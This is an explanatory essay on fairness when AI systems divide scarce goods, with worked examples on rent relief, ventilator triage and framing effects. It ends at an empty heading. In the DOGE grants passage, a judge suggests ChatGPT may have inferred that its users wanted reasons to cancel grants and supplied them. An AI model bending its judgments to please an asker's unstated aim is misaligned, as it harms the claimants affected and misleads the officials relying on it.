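# When an AI's distributive choices should change with who is asking and why

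## AI systems that divide scarce things among people

A distributive choice determines who gets how much of something when there is too little to satisfy everyone. It may divide money, medical care, household goods or an official's working hours. Public bodies, companies and private people now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make some of these choices, or ask them for advice. The resulting division is an allocation. A claimant is a person who may receive a share, and the asker is the person who sends the request to the AI. The asker may be a claimant, the person who decides, or neither.

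Governments used computers for this work before the current generation of AI. Arkansas used an algorithm to set home-care benefits under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours of care. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state, found that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. He eventually worked it out himself, which is at least possible with a formula because it takes a fixed list of inputs and treats each in a fixed way.

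Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, have no such list. Anything in the request can change the answer, including the claimants' circumstances, the order in which the asker names them, the tone of the wording and whatever the asker inadvertently reveals about themselves. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) contrast language models, which lack transparent principles, with older decision software that runs on explicit rules an auditor can check.

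### Models, prompts and personas

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this type.

A prompt is the text given to a model, and the model's answer continues from it. A system prompt is the part that the organisation deploying the model writes in advance, usually out of the user's sight, to set out the model's job and rules. A template is fixed wording and layout into which someone puts the details of each case, so that many cases can be presented in the same form. A persona is a character or personality assigned to the model in the prompt. For instance, in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) told models to act as someone who cares about a particular kind of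 fairness.

### Three positions of the asker

Some people ask an AI for a share of something scarce for themselves. A patient who describes a symptom in the NHS App, the phone app of England's public health service, is claiming one of a limited number of doctors' appointments. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that a tool called Smart Triage already lets more than a million patients describe their symptoms and book an appointment directly. Previously, a receptionist or doctor would have sorted the request within 24 hours. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a more widely available triage tool, due to reach every user of the app by April 2028. It will adapt its questions to the patient's replies, then either direct the patient to a service (a doctor, a pharmacy, an emergency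 department or self-care advice) or give clinicians the information they need to set priorities. NHS England describes the tool only as AI, without naming the type of model. The stated purpose of an allocation is what the asker or the deploying organisation says it is for. Here, NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, said the tool would help those most in need of an appointment get one sooner.

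An official deciding among other people is in a different position. In March 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, began choosing which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. One of them, Justin Fox, put short grant descriptions through ChatGPT with a template that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters, but never defined DEI for the model. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which sued over the cancellations, counts 1,162 descriptions processed this way. According to the judge's ruling, the projects marked "Yes" included a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

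The template did not mention that money was at stake, and the model looked at each description alone. Yet its answers helped determine an allocation among more than a thousand claimants, none of whom took part in the exchange. The administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, and the court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. Collins (2026) reports in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that government lawyers had argued any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, but Judge McMahon rejected the argument because ChatGPT was the government's chosen instrument. McMahon also suggested that, after so many requests of the same form, the model may have inferred that the users wanted reasons to cancel and supplied them, in which case an unstated purpose helped decide the result.

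Official uses can be more modest. The Department for Work & Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a British system that reads about 25,000 letters a day from the public and lists the writers who may be at risk, for example from suicide or domestic violence. Trained staff then read the letters and decide whether to step in. The scanner helps divide the staff's prompt attention, which is scarce, but has no part in deciding who is entitled to a benefit. Uses closer to entitlement decisions are coming. Axios reports that Florida's legislators put an AI check of eligibility for food aid into the state's 2027 budget.

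The remaining kind of asker is a customer, who wants something for themselves, as a patient does, but expects the AI to act as their buyer. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a service that finds products to fit a shopper's budget, preferences and constraints and shows them side by side. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) studies agents (AI systems that can look things up and take actions) that have access to a user's profile and email. The agents pick five options from a catalogue of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes.

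An AI shopping system divides scarce things among its many customers, though this may not be apparent when one person shops. It determines who sees the cheap fare and who sees the expensive one, and sellers compete for the few places on each shortlist. Most people still make purchases themselves. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier.

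Whether an AI should take a person's side depends on that person's position. A customer can fairly expect it to, but a patient cannot expect it to favour them over the other patients in the queue, and an official who asked for favouritism would be asking for misconduct.

### The dictator game and division among third parties

Much of what researchers know about sharing comes from a simple experiment called the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to give to a second player, who must accept. The dictator keeps the rest, so a dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. In the related ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing, so a proposer may offer half just to avoid a refusal. The dictator game removes that motive because the second player cannot refuse.

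In the dictator game, every dollar a player gives away is a dollar they lose, so the amount reflects both what they think is fair and how much they are willing to pay for it. A player who gives $2 out of $10 may think $2 is fair, or may think $5 is fair but prefer to keep the difference. Having the player divide $10 between two strangers removes this ambiguity, because the player gains nothing from any split. An executor, a triage nurse and a grants officer are closer to this second case.

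A language model can't keep the money it divides, so whether it has a stake in the outcome depends on the role the prompt assigns. A model playing the dictator game writes as a person who will keep whatever is left over. Hosseini and Khanna mostly cast their models as outside planners who divide goods among other people, but in some trials they made the model one of the recipients. In Han and colleagues' study, somebody else has already made the division, and the model is one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. It learns what each item is worth to it and which items it received, then answers whether its share is acceptable or whether it would swap with another pirate. Results from one of these roles may not carry over to the others. For example, a model's generosity with its own imaginary money is weak evidence of how it would rank two patients.

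### Principles of division

Six principles recur in the study of fair division. The first four are easier to explain in terms of each person's payoff, which is the total value to that person of whatever they receive.

- Equality of outcome asks for payoffs as close together as possible. Economists call this equitability, and measure it by the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person.
- Envy-freeness asks that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. If *v*ᵢ(A) is the value of a bundle A to person *i*, then *v*ᵢ(own bundle) must be at least *v*ᵢ(anyone else's bundle), for every *i*.
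- Helping the worst-off means choosing the allocation in which the lowest payoff is as high as it can be. The usual name is maximin, and economists associate the idea with the philosopher John Rawls.
- Greatest total benefit means choosing the allocation with the largest sum of payoffs, however unevenly it falls.
- Need directs more to a claimant who would be worse off without a share.
- Desert directs more to a claimant to whom others owe it because of effort, contribution or conduct. Some authors say "merit" instead.

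None of these is the same as an equal split, which gives every claimant the same amount. If everyone values money alike, splitting it equally also produces equal payoffs and no envy, but a clock and a radio may be impossible to split equally.

### Two people and three goods

Hosseini and Khanna give a small example in which the principles lead to different divisions. With names added for the people and goods, someone is dividing a clock, a lamp and a radio between Ruth and Omar. Ruth values them at 45, 20 and 35; Omar values them at 35, 40 and 25. The goods can't be split, but the person dividing them may leave one out.

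| Principle | Ruth gets | Omar gets | Left out | Payoffs (Ruth, Omar) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of outcome | radio | clock | lamp | (35, 35) | 70 |
| Envy-freeness | clock | lamp | radio | (45, 40) | 85 |
| Helping the worst-off | clock | lamp, radio | nothing | (45, 65) | 110 |
| Greatest total benefit | clock, radio | lamp | nothing | (80, 40) | 120 |

Apart from giving nobody anything, only one allocation makes the payoffs exactly equal, at (35, 35). It wastes the lamp, and Ruth would rather have Omar's clock. It is also not Pareto optimal, meaning that some other allocation improves one person's payoff without lowering anyone's, because both people would do better under (45, 65).

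Envy-freeness also requires waste here. Ruth and Omar each value the three goods together at 100, so once all three are handed out, anyone whose bundle is worth less than 50 to them prefers the other's. No complete division gives both of them at least 50. Giving Ruth the clock, Omar the lamp, and the radio to no one removes the envy, since each prefers their own item to the other's. Strict envy-freeness is often impossible with indivisible goods, so theorists also use a weaker test, which Han and colleagues include among theirs: any envy must disappear when one item is removed from the envied bundle. Both complete divisions in the table pass this test, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

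To help the worst-off person, the divider chooses the split with the highest minimum (the maximin choice), which is (45, 65), where Ruth has 45. To get the greatest total, the divider gives each good to whoever values it more, so Ruth gets the clock and the radio and Omar gets the lamp. Compared with the maximin choice, Ruth gains 35 points and Omar loses 25.

Three of these principles assume that a point of value to Ruth equals a point of value to Omar. If all of Omar's numbers were doubled, the division with the greatest total would give him everything, for payoffs of (0, 200). The division with payoffs of (80, 40) would then have payoffs of (80, 80), making it both the equal choice and the best for the worst-off. Only envy-freeness would give the same results as before, because it compares each person's valuations only with that person's other valuations. An AI that divides things by reported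 value therefore has to trust, or somehow adjust, what people say things are worth to them.

Need and desert cannot be applied to the example as it stands, because it gives only six numbers and no facts about who Ruth and Omar are. If the goods come from the estate of an aunt whom Ruth nursed for years, desert is a reason to favour (80, 40). If instead Omar has just lost his home and owns almost nothing, need is a reason to favour (45, 65). The case for each allocation changes with these facts about Ruth and Omar, even though the goods and the valuations stay the same.

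### Invariance and sensitivity

An allocation is invariant to a feature of the request if it stays the same when that feature changes. Listing Omar before Ruth, for example, should not change what either of them receives. An allocation is sensitive to a feature if it changes in a stated direction when that feature changes. If Omar has lost his home and the purpose is to relieve hardship, he should receive a larger share.

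Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce several different allocations. For this reason, Hosseini and Khanna gave each model each problem 100 times. Since a single changed answer may be chance, "the same allocation" has to mean the same spread of answers over many runs.

Consistency alone is a poor goal for a model that divides goods among people, because the model should ignore some differences between requests and respond to others. A model that always followed the wishes of the first person named would let the order of the names decide who gets the goods, which it shouldn't. But a model that split money equally in every case would be perfectly consistent and still give the same sum to someone who cannot afford food as to someone with a full larder.

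Hosseini and Khanna separate semantic changes to a prompt, such as a new intention or persona, from non-semantic ones, such as a new template or a new order of the goods. A change that leaves the meaning alone gives no reason to change the allocation. It is often harder to decide whether a change in meaning should affect the allocation. The request may come from Omar or from the executor of the estate. The asker may mention being rich, claim without proof that Ruth promised to give up the clock, or instruct the model to ignore hardship. A model will respond to some of these differences whether or not anyone has decided that it should.

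## How to tell a relevant difference from an irrelevant one

The traditional answer is to treat like cases alike and different cases differently. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle traced quarrels over shares to equals receiving unequal shares or unequals receiving equal ones. He wrote that everyone accepts that shares should follow merit, but that people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identified it with being a free man, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence.

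Aristotle also gave an example with a clear answer, the distribution of flutes. Among equally skilled players, the better-born have no claim to better flutes, because good birth does not improve anyone's playing. The best player should get the best flute, even if he is plain and comes from a humble family.

Flutes are easy to allocate because nobody disputes what a flute is for. In "Justice and Morality", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that any group of people are alike in some ways and different in others. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike therefore "must remain an empty form" until somebody settles which similarities and differences matter. A court trying murderers should ignore their hair colour but take insanity into account, and neither judgement follows from the maxim.

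Hart thought a law's purpose often shows which differences between people are relevant. If a law exists to relieve poverty, officials must attend to how much each claimant needs. A law on who may make a will may exclude children, because the relevant difference is the capacity for rational decision. But a law can itself be unjust. Officials could impartially apply a law that bars people from public parks because of their colour, punishing only those who broke it, and only after a fair trial. Criticising the law itself requires a wider moral outlook, and Hart accepted that people with fundamentally different outlooks may never agree.

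The same two levels exist when an AI divides things. If a housing charity deploys a model to relieve hardship, that purpose determines most of what is relevant, and a tester can check the model's answers against it. But testing for consistency can't establish whether the charity chose a fair purpose.

### Whether the maxim adds anything

Some legal scholars drew a harsher conclusion than Hart's. Westen, in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argued that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is superfluous. Anyone who uses it needs outside values to determine which people and which treatments are alike, and those values make the maxim unnecessary. Suppose a charity's rule is to pay whatever rent a tenant is short of. The rule already gives $200 to every tenant who is $200 short, so adding the maxim changes nobody's payment.

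Peters, another law professor, agreed that the traditional principle is a tautology, but he distinguished it from a version with some content, in which the treatment one person received is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. If the charity mistakenly overpays one tenant by $100, its rule gives the next tenant no reason to expect an extra $100. Under the version with content, the overpayment is some reason to give a similar tenant the extra $100 too. Legal precedent goes further, according to *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, because courts that follow it deliberately treat different events and decisions as if they were alike, for the sake of other goals.

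Even if Westen is right, the maxim is useful for testing a language model. The order of names on a list doesn't matter under equality, need, desert or total benefit, so a tester can call it irrelevant without a complete theory of relevance. If a model's payments change with the order, it has made a mistake under all four principles, though the tester may not be able to tell which answer was right.

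### Universalizability, anonymity and the nature of the good

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that a person who judges one case must judge any other case the same way if it is alike in the relevant respects. A caseworker who thinks one tenant should come before another because she has children must accept that the order would reverse if only the other tenant had children. "Because she is my cousin Leila" fails this standard unless the caseworker would let everyone favour their own cousins. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare insisted that universalizability is a logical thesis and that no substantial moral conclusion follows from it alone, so a person could universalize even a rule that the tallest tenant always comes first.

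Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's interests or votes into one decision, has a related condition called anonymity, which requires that an outcome count as equally good when people trade places in it. In the earlier example of the clock, the lamp and the radio, payoffs of 45 for Ruth and 65 for Omar would be as good as 65 for Ruth and 45 for Omar. This rules out favouritism, but it also rules out considering what people deserve, because it excludes facts such as Ruth having nursed the aunt who owned the goods. In a weaker form of the condition, Ruth and Omar trade everything, including the years of nursing, except their names. The divider must then treat an Omar who nursed the aunt as they would have treated Ruth. This weaker form suits tests of AI systems better because it forbids only giving weight to who someone is, apart from any facts about them.

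Neither condition identifies which facts should count. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that this depends on the good being distributed. A good's meaning in the society that values it determines the proper grounds for sharing it out. Medical care should go to the sick, public office to the qualified and honours to those who have earned them. In Walzer's view, injustice typically arises when people use one good to get another on the wrong grounds, as when the rich pay to skip the queue for treatment.

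Walzer's argument explains why wealth is irrelevant when choosing between two patients but relevant when choosing between two applicants for food aid. It helps less when people disagree about what a good means. A university place may be a reward for past work or a preparation for future work, and the two meanings favour different applicants.

### Three tenants and $900

A purpose can leave a lot undecided. Suppose a charity has $900 for tenants who are behind on their rent. Leila owes $200, Tom owes $300 and Grace owes $700, a total of $1,200. A caseworker asks an AI how to divide the money.

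| Rule | Leila | Tom | Grace | Debt remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $300 | $300 | $300 | Grace owes $400 |
| In proportion to need | $150 | $225 | $525 | Leila owes $50, Tom $75, Grace $175 |
| Equal shares capped at need | $200 | $300 | $400 | Grace owes $300 |

An equal split ignores the shortfalls and gives Leila $100 more than she owes. Division in proportion to need pays three quarters of every debt, because $900 is three quarters of $1,200. The capped rule starts from $300 each but pays nobody more than their shortfall. Leila's spare $100 goes to Grace, since Tom's $300 already covers his debt.

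If the purpose is to clear rent debts, the equal split is hard to defend. That purpose doesn't favor either of the other two rules, since both respond to need. Division in proportion to need leaves all three tenants with some debt, while the capped rule leaves all the remaining debt with Grace. If the landlords will evict anyone who still owes rent, that might decide the matter in favor of the capped rule, because it would keep Leila and Tom housed, while proportional division would keep nobody housed.

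### Invariance and sensitivity as formulas

Let *x* stand for everything in the request: the claimants and the facts about them, the money, the purpose, the evidence and the wording. An allocation rule *f* turns *x* into a list of shares. For the capped rule, *f*(*x*) = (200, 300, 400).

Let *T* be a change that should not matter. The rule is invariant to *T* if

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), up to relabelling.

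"Up to relabelling" allows for changes in the order of the claimants. If the caseworker lists Grace first, then Leila, then Tom, the capped rule should return (400, 200, 300). The amounts appear in a different order, but each tenant gets the same money.

Let *S* be a change that should favour claimant *i*. The rule is sensitive to *S* in the right direction if

*f*ᵢ(*S*(*x*)) > *f*ᵢ(*x*).

If Leila's shortfall grows from $200 to $300, her share rises from $150 to about $208 under a split proportional to need, and from $200 to $300 under the capped rule. Under an equal split, her share stays at $300 because it does not depend on her need.

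Requiring a strict increase is sometimes too demanding. If Grace's shortfall grows from $700 to $800, division in proportion to need raises her share from $525 to about $554, but the capped rule still gives her $400, since any more would have to come from tenants who already receive less than she does. A tester who accepts either rule can require only that Grace's share not fall. Tests should use the strict inequality only when every acceptable rule would change the share. The formula also specifies only the direction of the change, because the size depends on the rule.

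A good rule satisfies the first formula for every irrelevant *T* and the second, strictly or weakly, for every relevant *S*. For a language model, *f*(*x*) is the spread of allocations over many runs, so a tester compares whole spreads for *T* and average shares for *S*. The formulas don't determine which changes are relevant, so on their own they only express Hart's empty form in symbols.

### A test in four parts

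To sort the changes, one can check whether a change alters any of the following:

- a claimant's claim, meaning whatever gives that person a reason to receive a share, such as need or desert;
- the thing to be divided, including how much of it there is and what it will do for people;
- the purpose of the decision, or the authority of whoever makes it;
- the evidence for any of these.

If a change alters none of them, the allocation should stay the same. If it alters at least one, the allocation may move in the direction that the alteration supports, but it need not always move, as the capped rule shows when Grace's debt grows to $800. It is best to settle the purpose before the claims, because the purpose largely determines which facts about a person count as claims.

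| Change to the tenants' case | What it alters | Proper effect on the division |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker lists Grace first | Nothing | None |
| "Tenant A", "Tenant B" and "Tenant C" replace the names | Nothing | None |
| Leila's shortfall rises to $300 | Her claim | Leila gets more under either rule based on need |
| A donor adds $300 | The amount of money | Everyone's debt can be cleared |
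| The landlords will evict anyone who still owes rent | What the money will do | Paying part of every debt becomes hard to defend |
| The $900 turns out to be a refund, because the landlord overcharged each tenant by $300 | The purpose, and the claims with it | $300 each |
| A bank statement confirms Grace's figure | The evidence | Grace gets more if the AI had discounted her figure; otherwise none |
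| Grace sends a more eloquent letter with the same facts | Nothing | None |
| Grace sends the request, instead of the caseworker | Perhaps the evidence and the authority | None on the claims themselves, though her figures may need checking |
| "Grace has paid $500 of her rent" replaces "Grace owes $700 of her rent" | Perhaps the evidence | Usually none |
| Grace lost the rent money gambling | Her claim, on some views | Disputed |

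The tenants' needs are the same when the money is a refund, but they no longer matter because the money already belongs to the tenants in equal parts. The equal split, which was the worst of the three rules for a hardship fund, is now the only correct one. Training a model simply to give more to whoever needs more would therefore be a mistake.

Eloquence is harder to handle in practice than it looks in the table. A tenant who writes badly may leave out facts that would help her, such as a disability or an eviction date. The AI should not reward good prose, but it can reasonably ask the weaker writer for the missing facts before dividing anything.

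### Wordings that carry information

The main complication arises when "owes $700" is changed to "has paid $500". If Grace's rent is $1,200, each statement is true whenever the other is, so the change seems irrelevant under the test. Psychologists traditionally took the same view. Under their principle of description invariance, equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision, and they call it a framing effect when they don't. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than "25% fat".

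In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that logical equivalence is the wrong standard. They proposed information equivalence, which holds when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which wording the speaker used. Speakers do not choose their words at random, so logically equivalent statements can easily fail this standard.

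The same two psychologists give a short probability argument in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Suppose speakers use wording A more often when some condition C holds than when it does not, that is, P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C). Then a listener who hears A should think C more likely than a listener who hears the alternative, B, that is, P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

Suppose half of a charity's tenants have recently begun to catch up on their rent. The caseworker writes "has paid" for 80% of these tenants and 40% of the others, and writes "owes" for the rest. The chance that a tenant is catching up is then two thirds if the caseworker wrote "has paid" and one quarter if the caseworker wrote "owes".

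Sher and McKenzie found that people do choose words this way. They had participants roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The dice were secretly weighted so that black could come up three times with either kind. When it did, 83% of the participants whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Participants tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they would have expected.

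Listeners notice the pattern. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one and then handed over one of the glasses. Those asked for a "half-empty" cup chose the glass that had started full more often than those asked for a "half-full" one. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of inference for ground beef, where the label "75% lean" may suggest that the beef is typically less lean than that. If so, a shopper who prefers beef with this label is using the label sensibly.

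In their defence of framing effects, Sher and McKenzie argue that the leaked information justifies the direction of the usual shift, but they leave open whether people shift by the right amount. They also think there is too little evidence to judge choices between risky options. In one preliminary experiment, participants described two programmes against a disease, one that would save 200 of 600 people for certain and one that gambled on saving everyone. Their wording reflected their own preferences, as 81% of those who preferred the certain programme described it by the number of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

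A speaker's preference can help a listener who wants advice, but it does not justify giving someone a larger share. If a caseworker's phrasing reveals that she likes Tom, the AI has learned nothing about Tom's claim. Information leaked through wording therefore has to pass the same four-part test as information stated openly. When a wording might convey real evidence of need, a tester can include that evidence in both versions. Each would give Grace's rent, what she has paid, what she owes and whether she is catching up. If the division still changes with the wording, leaked information is a weak justification for the change.

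### Descriptions that bring out different reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on other grounds. In *Against extensionality* (2022), he argues that a person can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who is told that his fleet will get wind only if he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez holds that each description brings out real reasons, and that a person facing a complicated decision should be open to all of them.

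The capped division of the $900, (200, 300, 400), can also be described as giving Grace the largest share or as leaving her the only tenant still in debt. Both descriptions are true, but the first makes the division sound generous to her and the second makes it sound harsh. Weisel and Zultan (2022) object in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On that view, the caseworker may like one aspect of the division and dislike another, but still needs a single judgement of the whole because the charity can pay out only one set of amounts.

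Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument does little to justify a language model giving different answers to different wordings, because it applies to people who know that both descriptions fit the same outcome. A model that sees each description in a separate conversation cannot compare them. A tester could put both descriptions in one request, vary which comes first, and check that the model reaches the same division. Bermúdez notes that showing people both wordings at once tends to correct the classic framing effects.

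### When the right principle depends on how bad things are

In the tenants' case, the facts changed while the principle of helping those in need stayed the same. Hospitals sometimes change the principle. They normally give priority to the sickest patients, but under "crisis standards of care" they favour those most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in an influenza pandemic made saving the most lives the primary goal. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) mathematically models rules that shift from helping the worst-off towards the greatest total benefit as a society's overall welfare falls.

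The obvious way to write such a rule leads to a contradiction. Suppose a planner has one ventilator, which would double the survival chance of either a frail patient, now at 10%, or a stronger one, now at 50%. The planner measures welfare by the average chance in a crisis and by the lowest chance in normal times, and a crisis means welfare below 40%. If the planner assumes a crisis, the ventilator goes to the stronger patient and the average is 55%, which is not a crisis. If the planner assumes normal times, it goes to the frail patient and the lowest chance is 20%, which is a crisis.

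Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the level of welfare used to choose the principle be the same as the level that results from applying it. In their simplest version, the weight on the worst-off rises smoothly with welfare, *v*, which lies between 0 and 1:

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × lowest

Here "average" is the patients' average chance of survival and "lowest" is the worst-off patient's chance. As *v* rises from 0 to 1, the weight shifts from the average to the lowest. Because *v* appears on both sides of the equation, we solve for it and get *v* = average ÷ (1 + average − lowest). The planner chooses the allocation with the highest *v*.

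The next table applies this formula to 60 ventilators and 100 patients, with the same chances of survival as before.

| Frail patients | Who comes first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | Welfare *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The frail | 72 | 20% | 0.474 |
| 10 | The strong | 76 | 10% | 0.458 |
| 30 | The frail | 56 | 20% | 0.412 |
| 30 | The strong | 68 | 10% | 0.430 |

The rule puts frail patients first when there are 10 of them, even though this saves four fewer lives in expectation. With 30 frail patients, putting them first would save 12 fewer, so the rule puts the strong first. The switch comes at 20 frail patients, or at a lower number if there are fewer ventilators.

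A frail patient can lose a ventilator because of how many other frail patients there are, even though her own condition hasn't changed. In the four-part test, this is a change in the thing to be divided, since ventilators have become scarcer relative to need. An AI that ranks the same two patients differently on an ordinary day and during a disaster may be applying one rule correctly, so a tester comparing the two answers needs to hold conditions fixed.

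The mathematics does not determine which way the principle should shift. Echenique and colleagues also characterise the opposite rule, which gives more priority to the worst-off as welfare falls, and they find examples in education. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students. In 2021, US pandemic relief law barred states from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere in the district. The same pattern may be right for incomes. One might choose $50,000 each for two people over $95,000 and $25,000, to keep both well clear of poverty, but choose $190,000 and $50,000 over $100,000 each.

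Someone has to decide, for each kind of good, whether to give more attention to the total or to the worst-off when times are hard. Either choice can still allow favouritism, because the paper's theorems do not require symmetry between people, so a designer who wants anonymity has to add it.

### Differences on which reasonable views divide

The most important disputed feature is responsibility for one's own need. Suppose Grace is behind on rent because she gambled, and Tom because he was in hospital. One view is that Grace's claim is weaker because she could have avoided the shortfall, and money that goes to her leaves less for people who could not have avoided theirs. The opposing view is that a hardship fund exists to relieve hardship, and eviction would leave either of them homeless. A practical objection to weighing blame is that the charity would have to find out whether Grace gambled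 by choice or because of an addiction, and a short application form is poor evidence for either. Economists and psychologists have run many experiments on how much weight people give to responsibility, but the results cannot settle how much weight people should give it.

The purpose of a distribution sometimes narrows the dispute over whether past conduct should count. An emergency department treats a reckless driver and the pedestrian he hit according to their injuries. A scheme that matches people's savings is designed to reward saving, so past conduct counts. A housing charity falls between the two, and unless it has stated a policy, the four-part test can only show that the disagreement is about what counts as a claim.

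People also disagree about social usefulness, which medical ethicists list among the main principles of triage. It would put a nurse ahead of other patients because she can go on to treat them. Other disputed features include age, length of residence and help already received. An AI can follow a policy on these questions that the deploying organisation has adopted openly and within the law. If there is no such policy, the AI can show the caseworker how the division changes under each view instead of silently choosing a view.

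A tester can check a model's answers on a feature whose relevance is disputed, without taking a side, by swapping the facts between claimants. In one version Grace gambled and Tom was in hospital, and the second version swaps these facts but leaves their debts unchanged. If gambling reduces Grace's share in the first version but not Tom's in the second, the model's answers treat responsibility inconsistently, and at least one is wrong whether or not gambling should count.

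## How people weigh need, effort and luck

People often change how they divide things when they learn why the claimants want them, even if every number stays the same. Yaari and Bar-Hillel showed this in *On Dividing Justly* (1984) with a question about fruit. A shipment of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados has to be divided between two men, Jones and Smith, who care about the fruit only as a source of a vitamin. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of it from each grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. The men can't trade afterwards.

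Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, typically aged 18 to 23, who found one such question at the end of their entrance exam. They had five minutes to pick the most just of several listed divisions. The most popular choice, with 82%, gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, which provides each man with 800 milligrams. Only 2% chose to give Jones all the grapefruit, which would produce the greatest total (1,200 milligrams for him and 600 for Smith).

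Other applicants were given a version in which the same numbers represented tastes. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either, and the two men are in the same tax bracket. In a third group's version, the numbers represented beliefs. Jones thinks a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith thinks each contains 50, and nobody knows the truth.

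| Jones gets | Smith gets | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 2% | 35% | 7% |

When the numbers described tastes, the most popular division was the one with the greatest total. A rule that takes only the 100s and 50s as input must treat needs and tastes alike, so no such rule can match these answers. An AI that knows only that Ruth values a clock at 45 and Omar at 35 has the same limitation, because it can't tell whether the numbers stand for needs or tastes. Needs and tastes can also be hard to tell apart. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials,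 and this requirement might count as a need, a taste or a matter of productivity.

### How far need goes

The same study tested what happens as Smith's need grows. If his body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, equal benefit requires cutting Jones to four grapefruit, so that each man gets 400 milligrams. Again 82% chose equal benefit, although Jones's condition had not changed. If Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equal benefit leaves Jones with two grapefruit and each man with about 200 milligrams. Support for equal benefit fell to 38%, and 27% let Jones keep six grapefruit. Most respondents favoured the worse-off man until helping him meant a very large loss for the other.

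Few people did the same for weak desires. When Smith would pay only $0.20 a pound, just 6% chose the division that compensated him for his weak desire, and the share who gave Jones all the grapefruit rose from 35% to 47%.

Respondents were split on whether a division should take account of the recipients' beliefs. In a simpler question, Laban divides an estate of $1,000 between two brothers who aren't on speaking terms. Reuben is sure the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon is sure it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each brother $500, while 48% gave Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each would think he had received half. The four-part test favours the equal split, because Reuben's mistake gives him no stronger claim to the money.

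Even when the two men differed only in their needs, people's choices depended on more than how much each man would benefit. In a further version, Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, plus a little of another vitamin, found only in avocados, to absorb it. Smith needs only the avocado vitamin. The possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the original question, yet 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, up from 2%. A likely reason is that Smith has no use for grapefruit in this version. The 1,200–600 division gives Jones all the grapefruit and splits the avocados evenly.

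The answers are about 45 years old, the questions were hypothetical, and the applicants were young and mostly born in Israel. But economists and graduate students in the United States and Israel gave nearly identical answers to the original question about needs, which suggests that the preference for equal benefit was not limited to the applicants.

### Accountability and three views of fairness

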